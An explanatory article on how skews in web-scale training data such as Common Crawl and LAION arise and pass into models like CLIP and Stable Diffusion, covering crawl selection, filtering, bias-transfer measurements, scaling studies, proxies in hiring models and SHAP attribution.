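# Training-data bias that persists despite transparency and oversight, and the limits of curating very large datasets

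## What is training-data bias, and how are web-scale datasets built?

Training-data bias is a systematic skew in who appears in the data an AI model learns from, how often they appear, and what they appear in connection with. Developers supply examples rather than writing rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. If most pictures labelled "nurse" show women, a model trained on them will probably draw nurses as women. Model bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs that is linked to a group or an attribute such as sex, religion or language.

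The largest models learn from web-scale datasets, which are collections of hundreds of millions of items or more that software gathers automatically from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual training set for a language model at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody reads all of that before training starts, but developers do choose what goes in through curation, which includes selecting, filtering, removing duplicates and rebalancing.

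### Three meanings of bias

Writers use "bias" to mean different things. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, algorithmic bias covers unjust or unequal outcomes. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) stays closer to the statistical sense, in which data or measurements depart systematically from their intended target, and uses "fairness" only for moral or legal concerns. In this sense, a bias can be harmless, and an engineer can even add one deliberately to cancel another.

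Whether data counts as biased depends largely on what it is compared with. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction between statistical and societal bias, which it credits to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018). Statistical bias is a gap between the world and the data's description of it, while societal bias is a gap between the world as it should be and as it is. A sample may therefore misrepresent a population or accurately record an unequal world, and in either case people can still ask whether the outcome is unfair.

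Lending shows how the three can occur separately. Suppose a bank trains a model on old loan records to predict who will repay, and Black borrowers make up 12% of its customers but only 2% of the records. The bank can fix this by collecting more records until the shares match, which should make the model's predictions for Black applicants more reliable. They may still be less reliable than those for white applicants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a small group can have its correct share of a dataset and still supply too few cases to learn from. But the average Black American also has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American, and the corrected records accurately reflect this. A model fitted to them may well give the average Black applicant a lower score, even with no access to anyone's race. Collecting more records will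 not close that gap, because it reflects a real difference in wealth and income rather than a sampling error.

Better data cannot settle whether the lower score is unfair. On one view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scores are fair when each group's average matches the group's actual repayment rate, and the corrected model could meet that standard. Anyone who thinks a lender should not rely on differences that past injustice produced will still object.

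### Choosing which pages to crawl

Many web-scale datasets start from the free archive of web pages published by Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007. Common Crawl builds the archive with a crawler, a program that requests web pages and stores copies. It reported that its November 2026 crawl contained 2.2 billion pages.

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study, examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 (64%) were trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl, and the true share may be higher because some developers disclosed too little to tell. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Its past use is also part of the reason developers keep using it. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out in 2021 to build an open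 multilingual model, included Common Crawl text in part because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

Baack also interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer about how pages get in. In August 2023 their database listed about 25 billion addresses, while a monthly crawl fetched three to five billion. Since 2017 the choice has rested mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a web domain by following links from other domains. For a domain $d$ it is

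$$H(d)=\sum_{x\neq d}\frac{1}{\text{dist}(x,d)}$$

where $\text{dist}(x,d)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $x$ to $d$. A domain that links directly to $d$ adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and so on. A newspaper with 10,000 domains linking straight to it scores at least 10,000. A village association with five direct links and forty more domains at two steps gets 25 from them. A high score improves a domain's chance of inclusion and also raises the number of its pages that the crawler fetches. The system adds points for addresses it has not fetched lately, yet about half of each month's addresses have appeared in earlier crawls.

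Nobody in this process chooses to exclude a topic or a people, but Baack argues in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, the conference version of the study, that the rule makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. Baack inferred this from the design and did not count the missing pages. A later simulation by Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, written at the Common Crawl Foundation, is consistent with this. It compared ways of choosing which sites to crawl when only 10% of pages could be covered. Taking sites in order of harmonic centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ke) compared with taking them at random. The real crawl also follows other rules, so the size of the effect there may differ.

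Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) note in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, so that page is lost to everyone who uses the crawl data.

Website owners also shape the crawl, because they can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl complies. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites block Common Crawl's crawler. Among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0% of the politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Other things changed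 in those five years, so blocking may explain only part of the fall.

Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English". Baack attributes this partly to the crawler running from the United States, where multilingual sites tend to serve their English version. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), English made up 42.08% of the November 2025 crawl, and Russian, the second most common language, made up 6.48%. The English share is plainly too high relative to the languages people speak, but not obviously too high relative to the sites they visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about half of the most visited sites are mainly in English, and that Common Crawl broadly resembles this popular web in language and topic, though it has less adult material and more German.

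### From stored page to trained model

A stored page is mostly code, so the next step is text extraction, which strips out menus and markup. Limits on page size can skew the data. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off content after 1 MiB, roughly a million bytes; the limit is now 5 MiB. A Hindi character takes three bytes in the standard web encoding and an English letter takes one, so Hindi text reaches the limit after about a third as many characters. The effect is probably small because few pages are that long.

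Language detection matters more, because developers who want an English dataset discard whatever their detector labels as another language, and developers who want Hausa or Uzbek depend on the detector to find it. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 language varieties. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. CLD2, the detector that Common Crawl uses, scored 79.3 on the web text for languages it covers and 49.5 when the others counted as zero. The web-text scores may be too high, because the team used existing detectors to find most of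 the pages that volunteers labelled. Detectors also do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties, so even an English-only dataset can miss the English of some speakers.

Removing duplicates changes each source's share of the dataset. Developers usually combine several monthly crawls, and well-linked sites recur from month to month. If the software compares pages only within each crawl, the dataset includes those sites several times. If it removes near-copies aggressively, it can delete distinct pages that share a template, such as local notices that differ only in a name and a date.

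The next step is filtering, in which an automatic rule or classifier keeps or drops items. Which text counts as good depends on the examples or word lists the filter's makers chose. Ostendorff found that quality classifiers trained on English score English and non-English sites very differently, with some giving higher scores to English sites and others to non-English sites.

Developers mix the remaining web text with smaller sources they pick by hand, typically Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. They also choose the proportions. A source that supplies 1% of the tokens rises to nearly 4% if the developer includes it four times, and any skew in that source gains weight too. Giving Wikipedia extra weight, for example, also gives extra weight to the people who have Wikipedia articles.

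In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, a language model predicts the next token across this whole mixture, so it gets far more practice with common patterns than with rare ones. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* argues that the cultural knowledge in English texts is therefore likely to make up an even larger share of outputs than of the data, but it does not measure this.

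Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, which Baack describes, workers rank several answers to the same prompt and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. Skew at this stage comes from who the workers are and what the developer told them to reward. Post-training can also work against a skew from pretraining, so a finished model's bias may differ from that of the raw web text.

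### Image-text pairs, LAION and CLIP

Models that generate or recognise pictures learn from image-text pairs. Paying people to write hundreds of millions of captions would cost too much, so dataset builders use text already on web pages, such as alt text. Alt text is a short description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind users and browsers display when a picture fails to load. Site owners also fill it with product names or search keywords, so it may be a poor guide to what the picture shows.

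LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a nonprofit, built its datasets by searching Common Crawl for image links with alt text. LAION-400M, from 2021, has about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-5B, from 2022, has 5.85 billion. Because Common Crawl rarely stores images, LAION had to download them separately. It published the datasets as lists of links and texts.

To discard pairs in which the words had nothing to do with the picture, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, $u$, and the other half turns a text into a list of the same length, $v$. OpenAI trained both halves on 400 million pairs from the web, so that true pairs give lists pointing in similar directions and mismatched pairs do not. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

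$$\text{score}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

LAION-400M's builders dropped every image-text pair with a CLIP similarity score below 0.3. Alt text in a language that CLIP handles badly can score below 0.3 even when it describes the picture well. CLIP was itself trained on a large web dataset, which OpenAI never published, so that dataset helped determine what LAION-400M contains.

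### Why people cannot simply check the data

At five seconds per item, one person would need about 556,000 hours to check 400 million image-text pairs, or 278 working years of 2,000 hours each. Checking LAION-5B at the same rate would take more than 4,000 working years. Web pages would take longer per item, because five seconds is hardly enough to read one.

A rich company could meet the smaller figure by hiring 278 people for a year. Skew is a harder problem because it is a property of the whole collection rather than of any single item. A reviewer who sees a photograph of a female nurse has no reason to reject it. Detecting the imbalance requires counting how often "nurse" goes with a woman and how often with a man across millions of items, and that requires reliable labels for every picture.

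Developers and regulators therefore rely on safeguards that do not require reading all the data. Explanation shows which factors influenced a model's decision, so that someone can spot any improper ones. Human review lets a person correct or override the output. Disclosure has companies publicly describe the data they trained a model on. In curation with audits, developers filter or rebalance the dataset, and auditors examine it through samples, searches and automatic labels.

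## How much of a model's bias comes from its training data?

Bias transfer is the extent to which a measured skew in the data predicts a measured skew in the model. For a long time, researchers could not measure it for web-scale datasets because they could measure the skew only in the model. They could ask an image generator for a hundred pictures of nurses and count the women, but they did not know what share of the nurses in its training images were women. Some compared the output with official job statistics instead, but those describe the workforce and may not match what appears on the web.

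In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled about 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. They found that simple counts of which gender appears with which word predict much of the pattern of gender bias in models trained on this kind of data. They report that these counts can explain 60–70% of gender bias, a figure that is easy to misread without knowing how they calculated it.

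### Labelling 200 million people

The team's copy of LAION-400M, downloaded in September 2022, had about 91% of the original pairs because some links no longer worked. The team labelled the pictures with a series of models. A detector drew a box around each person it found, and the team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stopped agreeing reliably with human ones below that size. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.

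For gender, the team used three models that accept both pictures and text to sort a sample of three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, trained a smaller classifier on them and ran it on all the boxes. For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for countries and terms linked to seven categories (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White), then followed much the same procedure.

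The gender labels look accurate. The classifier scored 97.2% on held-out examples, which overstates its accuracy because all three models had already agreed on most of these examples, but it also scored 95% and 90% on two datasets with human labels. Two people checked 648 images and found no cases where it confused male with female, though they did find cases where it guessed a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

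The race labels are much less reliable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the two people, and 0.654 between the two people. So the classifier agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed, especially over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

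All of these labels describe how someone looks in a photograph. They cannot show how people identify themselves, and the gender labels exclude anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. This may matter less for studying bias transfer, because a model trained on the photographs also has only appearances to learn from.

Girrbach and colleagues found that men appeared in captions with crime words 57% more often than expected if crime words were unrelated to gender. People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often than expected, people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often (about three times the expected number), and White people 22% less often. Among captions with a clear positive or negative tone, 33% of those with men were negative, compared with 21% of those with women and 40% of those with people perceived as Middle Eastern.

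A caption with the word "murder" may go with a picture of the victim, a detective or an actor, so these figures do not show how many people were described as criminals. But CLIP's training brings the representations of a picture and its whole caption closer together, whatever the person's role. The labelling method may also have affected the Middle Eastern figure. The team found training examples for its classifier by searching for place names and related terms, so the classifier could have learned to recognise uniforms or desert backgrounds as well as faces.

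### Comparing the data with the models

The transfer test used two lists of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". After dropping words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, the team had 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other.

For the word "nurse", for example, the team found every caption containing it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. This share is the dataset's skew for "nurse".

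The model's skew comes from CLIP's similarity scores. The team took a set $F$ of pictures of women and a set $M$ of pictures of men, and calculated how similar CLIP rates each picture to the word. The association score for a category $c$ is

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

If pictures of women have an average similarity of 0.25 to "nurse", pictures of men have 0.23, and the standard deviation over all the pictures is 0.02, then $d$ is 1. CLIP places the word closer to the pictures of women when $d$ is positive and closer to the pictures of men when $d$ is negative.

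Each category then gives one point on a graph, with the share of women in the data on one axis and $d(c)$ on the other. The team fitted a straight line through the points and calculated

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\hat d(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\bar d\,\big)^2}$$

where $\hat d(c)$ is the line's prediction for a category and $\bar d$ is the average score. An $R^2$ of 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means that every point lies on the line.

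For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two outside image sets. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for the list with more adjectives and other general words, perhaps because those words often appear in captions unrelated to people.

The team ran a similar test on two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by measuring the share of women in pictures generated from prompts such as "A picture of a nurse". The test gave $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.63. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the test relies on LAION-5B having roughly the same skews as LAION-400M.

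### What an R-squared of 0.6 to 0.7 means

An $R^2$ of 60–70% describes differences between categories, such as why the model links "nurse" with women more strongly than "sailor". It does not mean that 60–70% of each stereotype comes from the data. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the line's typical error is 40% smaller than the error from guessing the average for every category. That is a strong relationship, but the line still predicts many individual words badly.

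$R^2$ also does not measure the size of the model's bias. If a model doubled every skew in its data, the points would still lie on a line, though a steeper one, so $R^2$ would be 1. It would also be 1 if a model shifted every category towards men by the same amount.

The result is also correlational, since nobody changed the captions and retrained the model. The share of women among pictured nurses is correlated with much else in the data, such as who appears in pictures of hospitals or next to words like "caring". The fit therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer added pictures of male nurses until women made up only half. Still, a CLIP model trained from scratch could hardly have learned to link "nurse" with women from anything but its training data. It is less certain which features of the data produce that link.

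The team calls its results for race inconclusive because too few captions combined the social categories with people perceived as non-white, even among 200 million labelled people.

### Indirect associations and amplification

Some of the scatter around the line must be measurement error, because wrong gender labels and an unrepresentative set of test pictures both weaken the fit. Indirect association could account for more of it. For example, "carer" might appear equally often with men and women, but in captions that also tend to include "nurse" and "gentle", words that appear more often with women elsewhere. A model can learn to link "carer" with women from these other words, even though direct counts show no skew. Girrbach and colleagues tested only direct counts and left indirect associations for later work.

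Amplification means that the skew in a model's outputs is larger than the skew in its training data. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use a measure built on the difference

$$\Delta_{at}=\hat P(t\mid a)-P(t\mid a)$$

where $P(t\mid a)$ is the share of group $a$ that has label $t$ in the data, and $\hat P(t\mid a)$ is the share in the model's answers. Suppose the data has equal numbers of men and women and labels 60% of the women and 40% of the men as cooking. If the model applies the label to 70% of the women and 30% of the men, it has amplified the skew by 10 percentage points for each group. If it answers 60% and 40%, it has passed the bias on in full without amplifying it.

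A model can amplify a bias in its data without any fault in the training. Suppose a model has to name the gender of a cook whose face is hidden, and 60% of the cooks in its data are women. It will be right most often if it answers "woman" every time, so women make up 60% of the cooks in the data but 100% of the cooks in its answers.

How much a model appears to amplify the bias in its training data depends on which training examples researchers compare its output with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined gender and occupations in Stable Diffusion, which at first appeared to amplify the skew in its training data, LAION. But many training captions state a person's gender, while the test prompts did not. The model did not amplify the bias when the researchers compared its output only with training examples whose captions do not mention gender, and amplification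 was minimal when they used training captions as prompts.

For example, suppose that 30 of 100 captions about engineers go with pictures of women, and 20 of those 30 say "female engineer". Of the 80 captions that don't mention gender, only 10 (12.5%) go with pictures of women. A generator that draws women for 12.5% of "engineer" prompts would seem to have cut the share from 30%, but it would have matched the captions most like the prompt. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions containing each word, so differences of this kind may explain some of the scatter in their scores too.

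Post-training cannot explain the scatter for CLIP, because those models had no such stage. It could matter a great deal for a chatbot.

### Does more data dilute the bias?

A larger sample from the same skewed source has the same skew. It represents the source more precisely and includes more rare cases, but the proportions change only if the mixture of data changes. The mixture did change when LAION grew from 400 million image-text pairs to the two billion English pairs of LAION-2B. The builders lowered the CLIP similarity cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in the larger dataset's alt text.

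In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, each trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B. They used standardised photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender and who all wore the same grey T-shirt. Each model chose the best match for each face from eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table gives the percentage of men's faces that three model designs labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then after training on LAION-2B. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 have about 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ViT-L-14 has 428 million.

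| Men | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99.5 → 79.6 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 12.4 → 77.4 |
| Latino | 98.1 → 51.0 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 1.9 → 71.2 |
| White | 89.3 → 33.3 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 8.1 → 61.3 |
| Asian | 88.9 → 9.6 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 0.0 → 28.9 |

With more data, the smaller models used "criminal" less and the larger model used it far more. In the larger model, the rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men, about a sixfold increase, and by 69 points for Latino men. The abstract gives these figures as percentages rather than percentage points.

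The racial gap sometimes grew even as the rate fell. In ViT-B-32, the difference between Black and White men grew from 10 points to 46 because the model had initially applied the label to nearly everyone, and the rate then fell much faster for White men.

In the larger model, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by about as much as the share labelled "suspicious person" fell, and the share labelled "human being" hardly changed, so one derogatory label mostly replaced another. For White women, the share labelled "human being" fell by 56 percentage points, while "suspicious person" rose by 34 and "criminal" by 21.

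Birhane and colleagues warn that someone could easily reverse such results by changing the labels, the wording of the prompt or the model design. The finding for larger models also comes from a single design, with one model trained on LAION-2B. It is good evidence that more data does not reliably remove racial bias, but it only weakly supports the claim that larger models generally become more biased with more data.

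Al Sahili (2025), in *Size ≠ Fairness*, found something similar for gender. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs doubled the gender bias in models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains CLIP models on public data. When model size and amount of data were matched, models trained on the data behind OpenAI's CLIP showed more gender bias, while those trained on LAION data showed more racial bias.

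In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models to measure how closely each model links groups, such as young and old people, with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training dataset predicted a model's bias, but neither the number of training pairs nor the number of parameters had a significant effect. This contradicts an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models by Berg and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, which found less gender bias in models trained on more data.

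Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, offer the best case for training on more data. They tested 194 models for reliance on shortcuts, such as guessing hair colour from a person's gender or the type of car from the background. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group a model handles worst, often blond men in the hair test. Models with more training data tended to do better, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Parameter count had a correlation with worst-group accuracy of 0.48 for hair and essentially none for cars.

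These findings can all be true, because the tests measure different things. A model that has seen more blond men may recognise them better and still link men with crime. Ghate and colleagues found the strongest bias in models trained on the DFN datasets, which a trained filter selected from web data. Yet models trained on one of these datasets, DFN-5B, had the highest average worst-group accuracy on the hair test of Sarridis and colleagues. So more data can help models rely less on shortcuts, but stereotypes seem to depend more on what the data contains than on how much there is.

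### Does pretraining bias survive fine-tuning?

Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Skews in web data would matter much less to these developers if fine-tuning replaced the bias from pretraining.

Ramos and colleagues tested this with ten CLIP models that had similar overall accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the language model Phi-3 and trained only a small network between the two, using the same data and settings each time. The finished systems answered questions about pictures and wrote captions. The team then used several measures of gender, skin-tone and ethnicity bias to check whether the more biased CLIP models had produced the more biased systems.

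None of the 28 correlation tests reached statistical significance. The strongest correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. The team thinks this is because training pulls every CLIP model's output towards the form of input the language model uses. The average similarity between the models' internal representations rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it, which left little difference between them.

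Ramos and colleagues conclude that pretraining bias becomes largely irrelevant, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate relationship. The tests also rely on differences between models. The CLIP models all came from one suite trained on LAION data, and if all ten had passed on the same stereotype to the same degree, the correlation would be zero. Phi-3 was also pretrained, so if the ten systems became alike by adapting to it, some of their shared bias may come from its pretraining text.

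Ramos and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments in which fine-tuning data had a large effect on bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) found that bias in text models after fine-tuning depended strongly on bias in the fine-tuning data and much less on bias from pretraining. However, correcting the fine-tuning data made a difference only for models that had never been pretrained, which suggests that pretraining may make some biases harder to change. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that pretraining bias matters in vision models when the fine-tuning data is scarce or itself biased.

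Developers with plenty of balanced fine-tuning data can therefore probably override much of what a vision model learned earlier, but many don't have such data. Others use CLIP without fine-tuning, for instance to search or label pictures, so its biases reach users directly.

### Missing people, biased labels and proxies

*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares three explanations for unfair models. The first, which people often give, is that the data had too few people from some groups, such as women or Black people. The second is label bias, which means that the answers a model learns from are skewed against a group, as when doctors miss a disease more often in poorer patients. The third is proxies, which are apparently neutral features, such as a postcode, that carry information about a protected attribute, a characteristic such as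 race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment.

The researchers used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, all far smaller than web-scale datasets. They deliberately damaged the training data but left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a good outcome, or with a disease that needs treating, whom the model correctly identifies.

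Removing members of one group from the training data had surprisingly little effect on the gap between groups. In a dataset on US incomes, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with all the women included and 0.09 with 80% of them removed. It reached 0.21 only when all of them were removed. In six of the eight comparisons, even removing the whole group did not significantly widen the gap. This is probably because the same features often predict the outcome in both groups, so a model can learn the relationship from one group and apply it to the other.

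Changing the labels increased bias far more than removing women from the data. When the team relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, the income gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as it did when they removed every woman. Relabelling all of the high-earning women raised it to 0.55. For chest X-rays, relabelling every woman who had a disease as healthy raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.48.

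Ceccon and colleagues go further and argue that if even 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence is thin. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The team warns against using its results to neglect inclusion, and recommends keeping scarce, well-labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing. This matters because too few examples can leave researchers unable to measure bias at all, as Girrbach and colleagues' inconclusive results on race show.

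In image-text data, the caption serves as the label. The excess of crime words in captions for people perceived as Black is therefore closer to label bias than to underrepresentation, and adding more pictures with similar captions would not fix it. It is unknown whether the effect is the same size in web data as in tables of incomes.

Biased labels did the most harm where proxies were strong. In the income data, given one random man and one random woman, a classifier using only the columns other than gender could tell which was which about 93% of the time. A model trained on biased labels could use those columns to treat women differently even without a gender column. When the team removed the columns most closely tied to gender, the same wrong labels widened the gap much less.

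## Why can a biased model look fair when its decisions are explained?

A model can score two groups differently even when group membership is not one of its inputs, because the inputs it does use carry much of the same information. An explanation of its decisions then lists only those inputs. Readers can spot the bias only if they know, or guess, that one of them is a proxy for the group.

### How a proxy passes on a past difference

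Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, all equally qualified. It hired 40% of group A and 20% of group B. It trains a model to predict hiring from a single input, the applicant's postcode. Of the two postcodes, 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the first, and the rest live in the second. Within each group, the employer hired at the same rate in both postcodes.

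The most accurate score the model can give each postcode is the share of its applicants whom the employer hired:

| | Group A | Group B | Total hired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First postcode | 180 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 190 of 500 | 38% |
| Second postcode | 20 of 50 | 90 of 450 | 110 of 500 | 22% |

The average score for each group then depends on where its members live:

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times 38\%+0.1\times 22\%=36.4\%$$

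$$\text{B: } 0.1\times 38\%+0.9\times 22\%=23.6\%$$

The gap is 12.8 percentage points, so 64% of the original 20-point gap survives even though group was never an input. If a share $p$ of each group lives in its main postcode, the surviving fraction is $(2p-1)^2$. The factor is squared because the mixing of groups shrinks the gap twice, first from 20 points between groups to 16 points between postcodes (38% against 22%), and then to 12.8 points when each group's scores are averaged over both postcodes. With $p$ at 99%, 19.2 of the 20 points would survive, while at 50% the gap would vanish because postcode would carry no information about group.

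The gap in decisions can be much larger than the gap in scores. If the employer interviews the 500 applicants with the highest scores, it interviews everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second, which amounts to 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

Dropping postcode would fix this model but leave it with nothing to predict from. Real models have many inputs, and several weak proxies can combine into a strong one, as the other columns did for gender in Ceccon and colleagues' income data.

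### Resumes without names

Many employers remove names and other identifying details from resumes before a person or model reads them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models still favour some groups when the only remaining clues are languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

The team collected 100 job descriptions from job sites in Singapore and had a language model write one resume for each. Every resume had a small weakness, such as slightly too little experience, so that the personal details added later could raise its score as well as lower it. The team made 40 further versions of each resume by adding a short section of these details, with five versions for men and five for women from each of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). One version might list Malay among the candidate's languages and volunteering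 at a mosque, and another might list Tamil and classical Indian dance. Qualifications and experience stayed the same. With the originals, this made 4,100 resumes.

The models could easily tell the groups apart, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, but gender took several clues. Gemini 3 Flash's score for gender was 0.474 with languages alone. It rose to 0.774 when activities were added, then to 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

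Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models in two hiring tasks. In one, a model chose between a resume with personal details and the original without them. The difference in win rate between the most and least favoured of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points across the models. In the other, a model scored each resume separately out of 100, and the team counted how often each group's resumes got the top score for the job. The difference in this rate averaged 6.3 percentage points.

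These gaps are modest, but the models tended to favour the same groups. Chinese men had the best average rank in both tasks. Indian candidates came last in the direct comparisons, and Malay women came last in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but in the direct comparisons Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity.

An employer might object that some of these details matter for the job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, could suggest technical skill. The team therefore ran a smaller test on four models, using resumes that differed only in the languages listed. The jobs didn't require any particular language. With all four models, the resume listing the Chinese-associated language won most often. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a recruiter in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement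 doesn't ask for it.

The team deliberately chose strong, stereotyped clues, so the results show that models can respond to such clues but don't measure how much discrimination happens in real hiring. The results also don't show where the preferences came from, because the team did not examine the models' training data.

Asking the models to write a short reason before deciding did not help. The average gap between groups rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both tasks. Some models improved and others got worse, and no test for a consistent direction was significant.

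### What feature attribution shows

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's decision. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time, and recording how far each new detail moves the score you would expect the model to give. The size of the move can depend on what you already know, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for feature $j$ as

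$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features revealed before $j$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average score for people who match the applicant on the features in $S$. The bracket is therefore the change from revealing $j$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come first.

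The hiring model has one feature, so there is only one order. Before anything is known about an applicant, the expected score is the average over all applicants, 30%. Learning that the applicant lives in the first postcode raises it to 38%, so postcode gets a credit of +8 points. For someone in the second postcode, the credit is −8. Both explanations are correct, since the model uses only postcode. But neither includes group, and a reader who doesn't know who lives where would have no reason to suspect that group is involved.

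Suppose an auditor does know each applicant's group and adds it as a second feature, which the model ignores. For a member of group A in the first postcode, revealing group first moves the expected score from 30% to 36.4%, and revealing postcode then moves it to 38%. If postcode is revealed first, it accounts for all 8 points and group adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders attributes 3.2 points to group and 4.8 to postcode.

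This version of SHAP exposes the link, but another common version does not. The second version fills in the unknown features at random from the whole pool of applicants, regardless of the known features, and gives group 0 and postcode 8. Which version is better depends on the purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work that criticises the first version for crediting features that have no effect on the model. For someone looking for proxies, though, the 3.2 points are the useful part of the answer.

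An auditor with data on group membership could also start by comparing the groups' average scores, 36.4% and 23.6%. This shows the gap without the explanation, which can then help find the input responsible.

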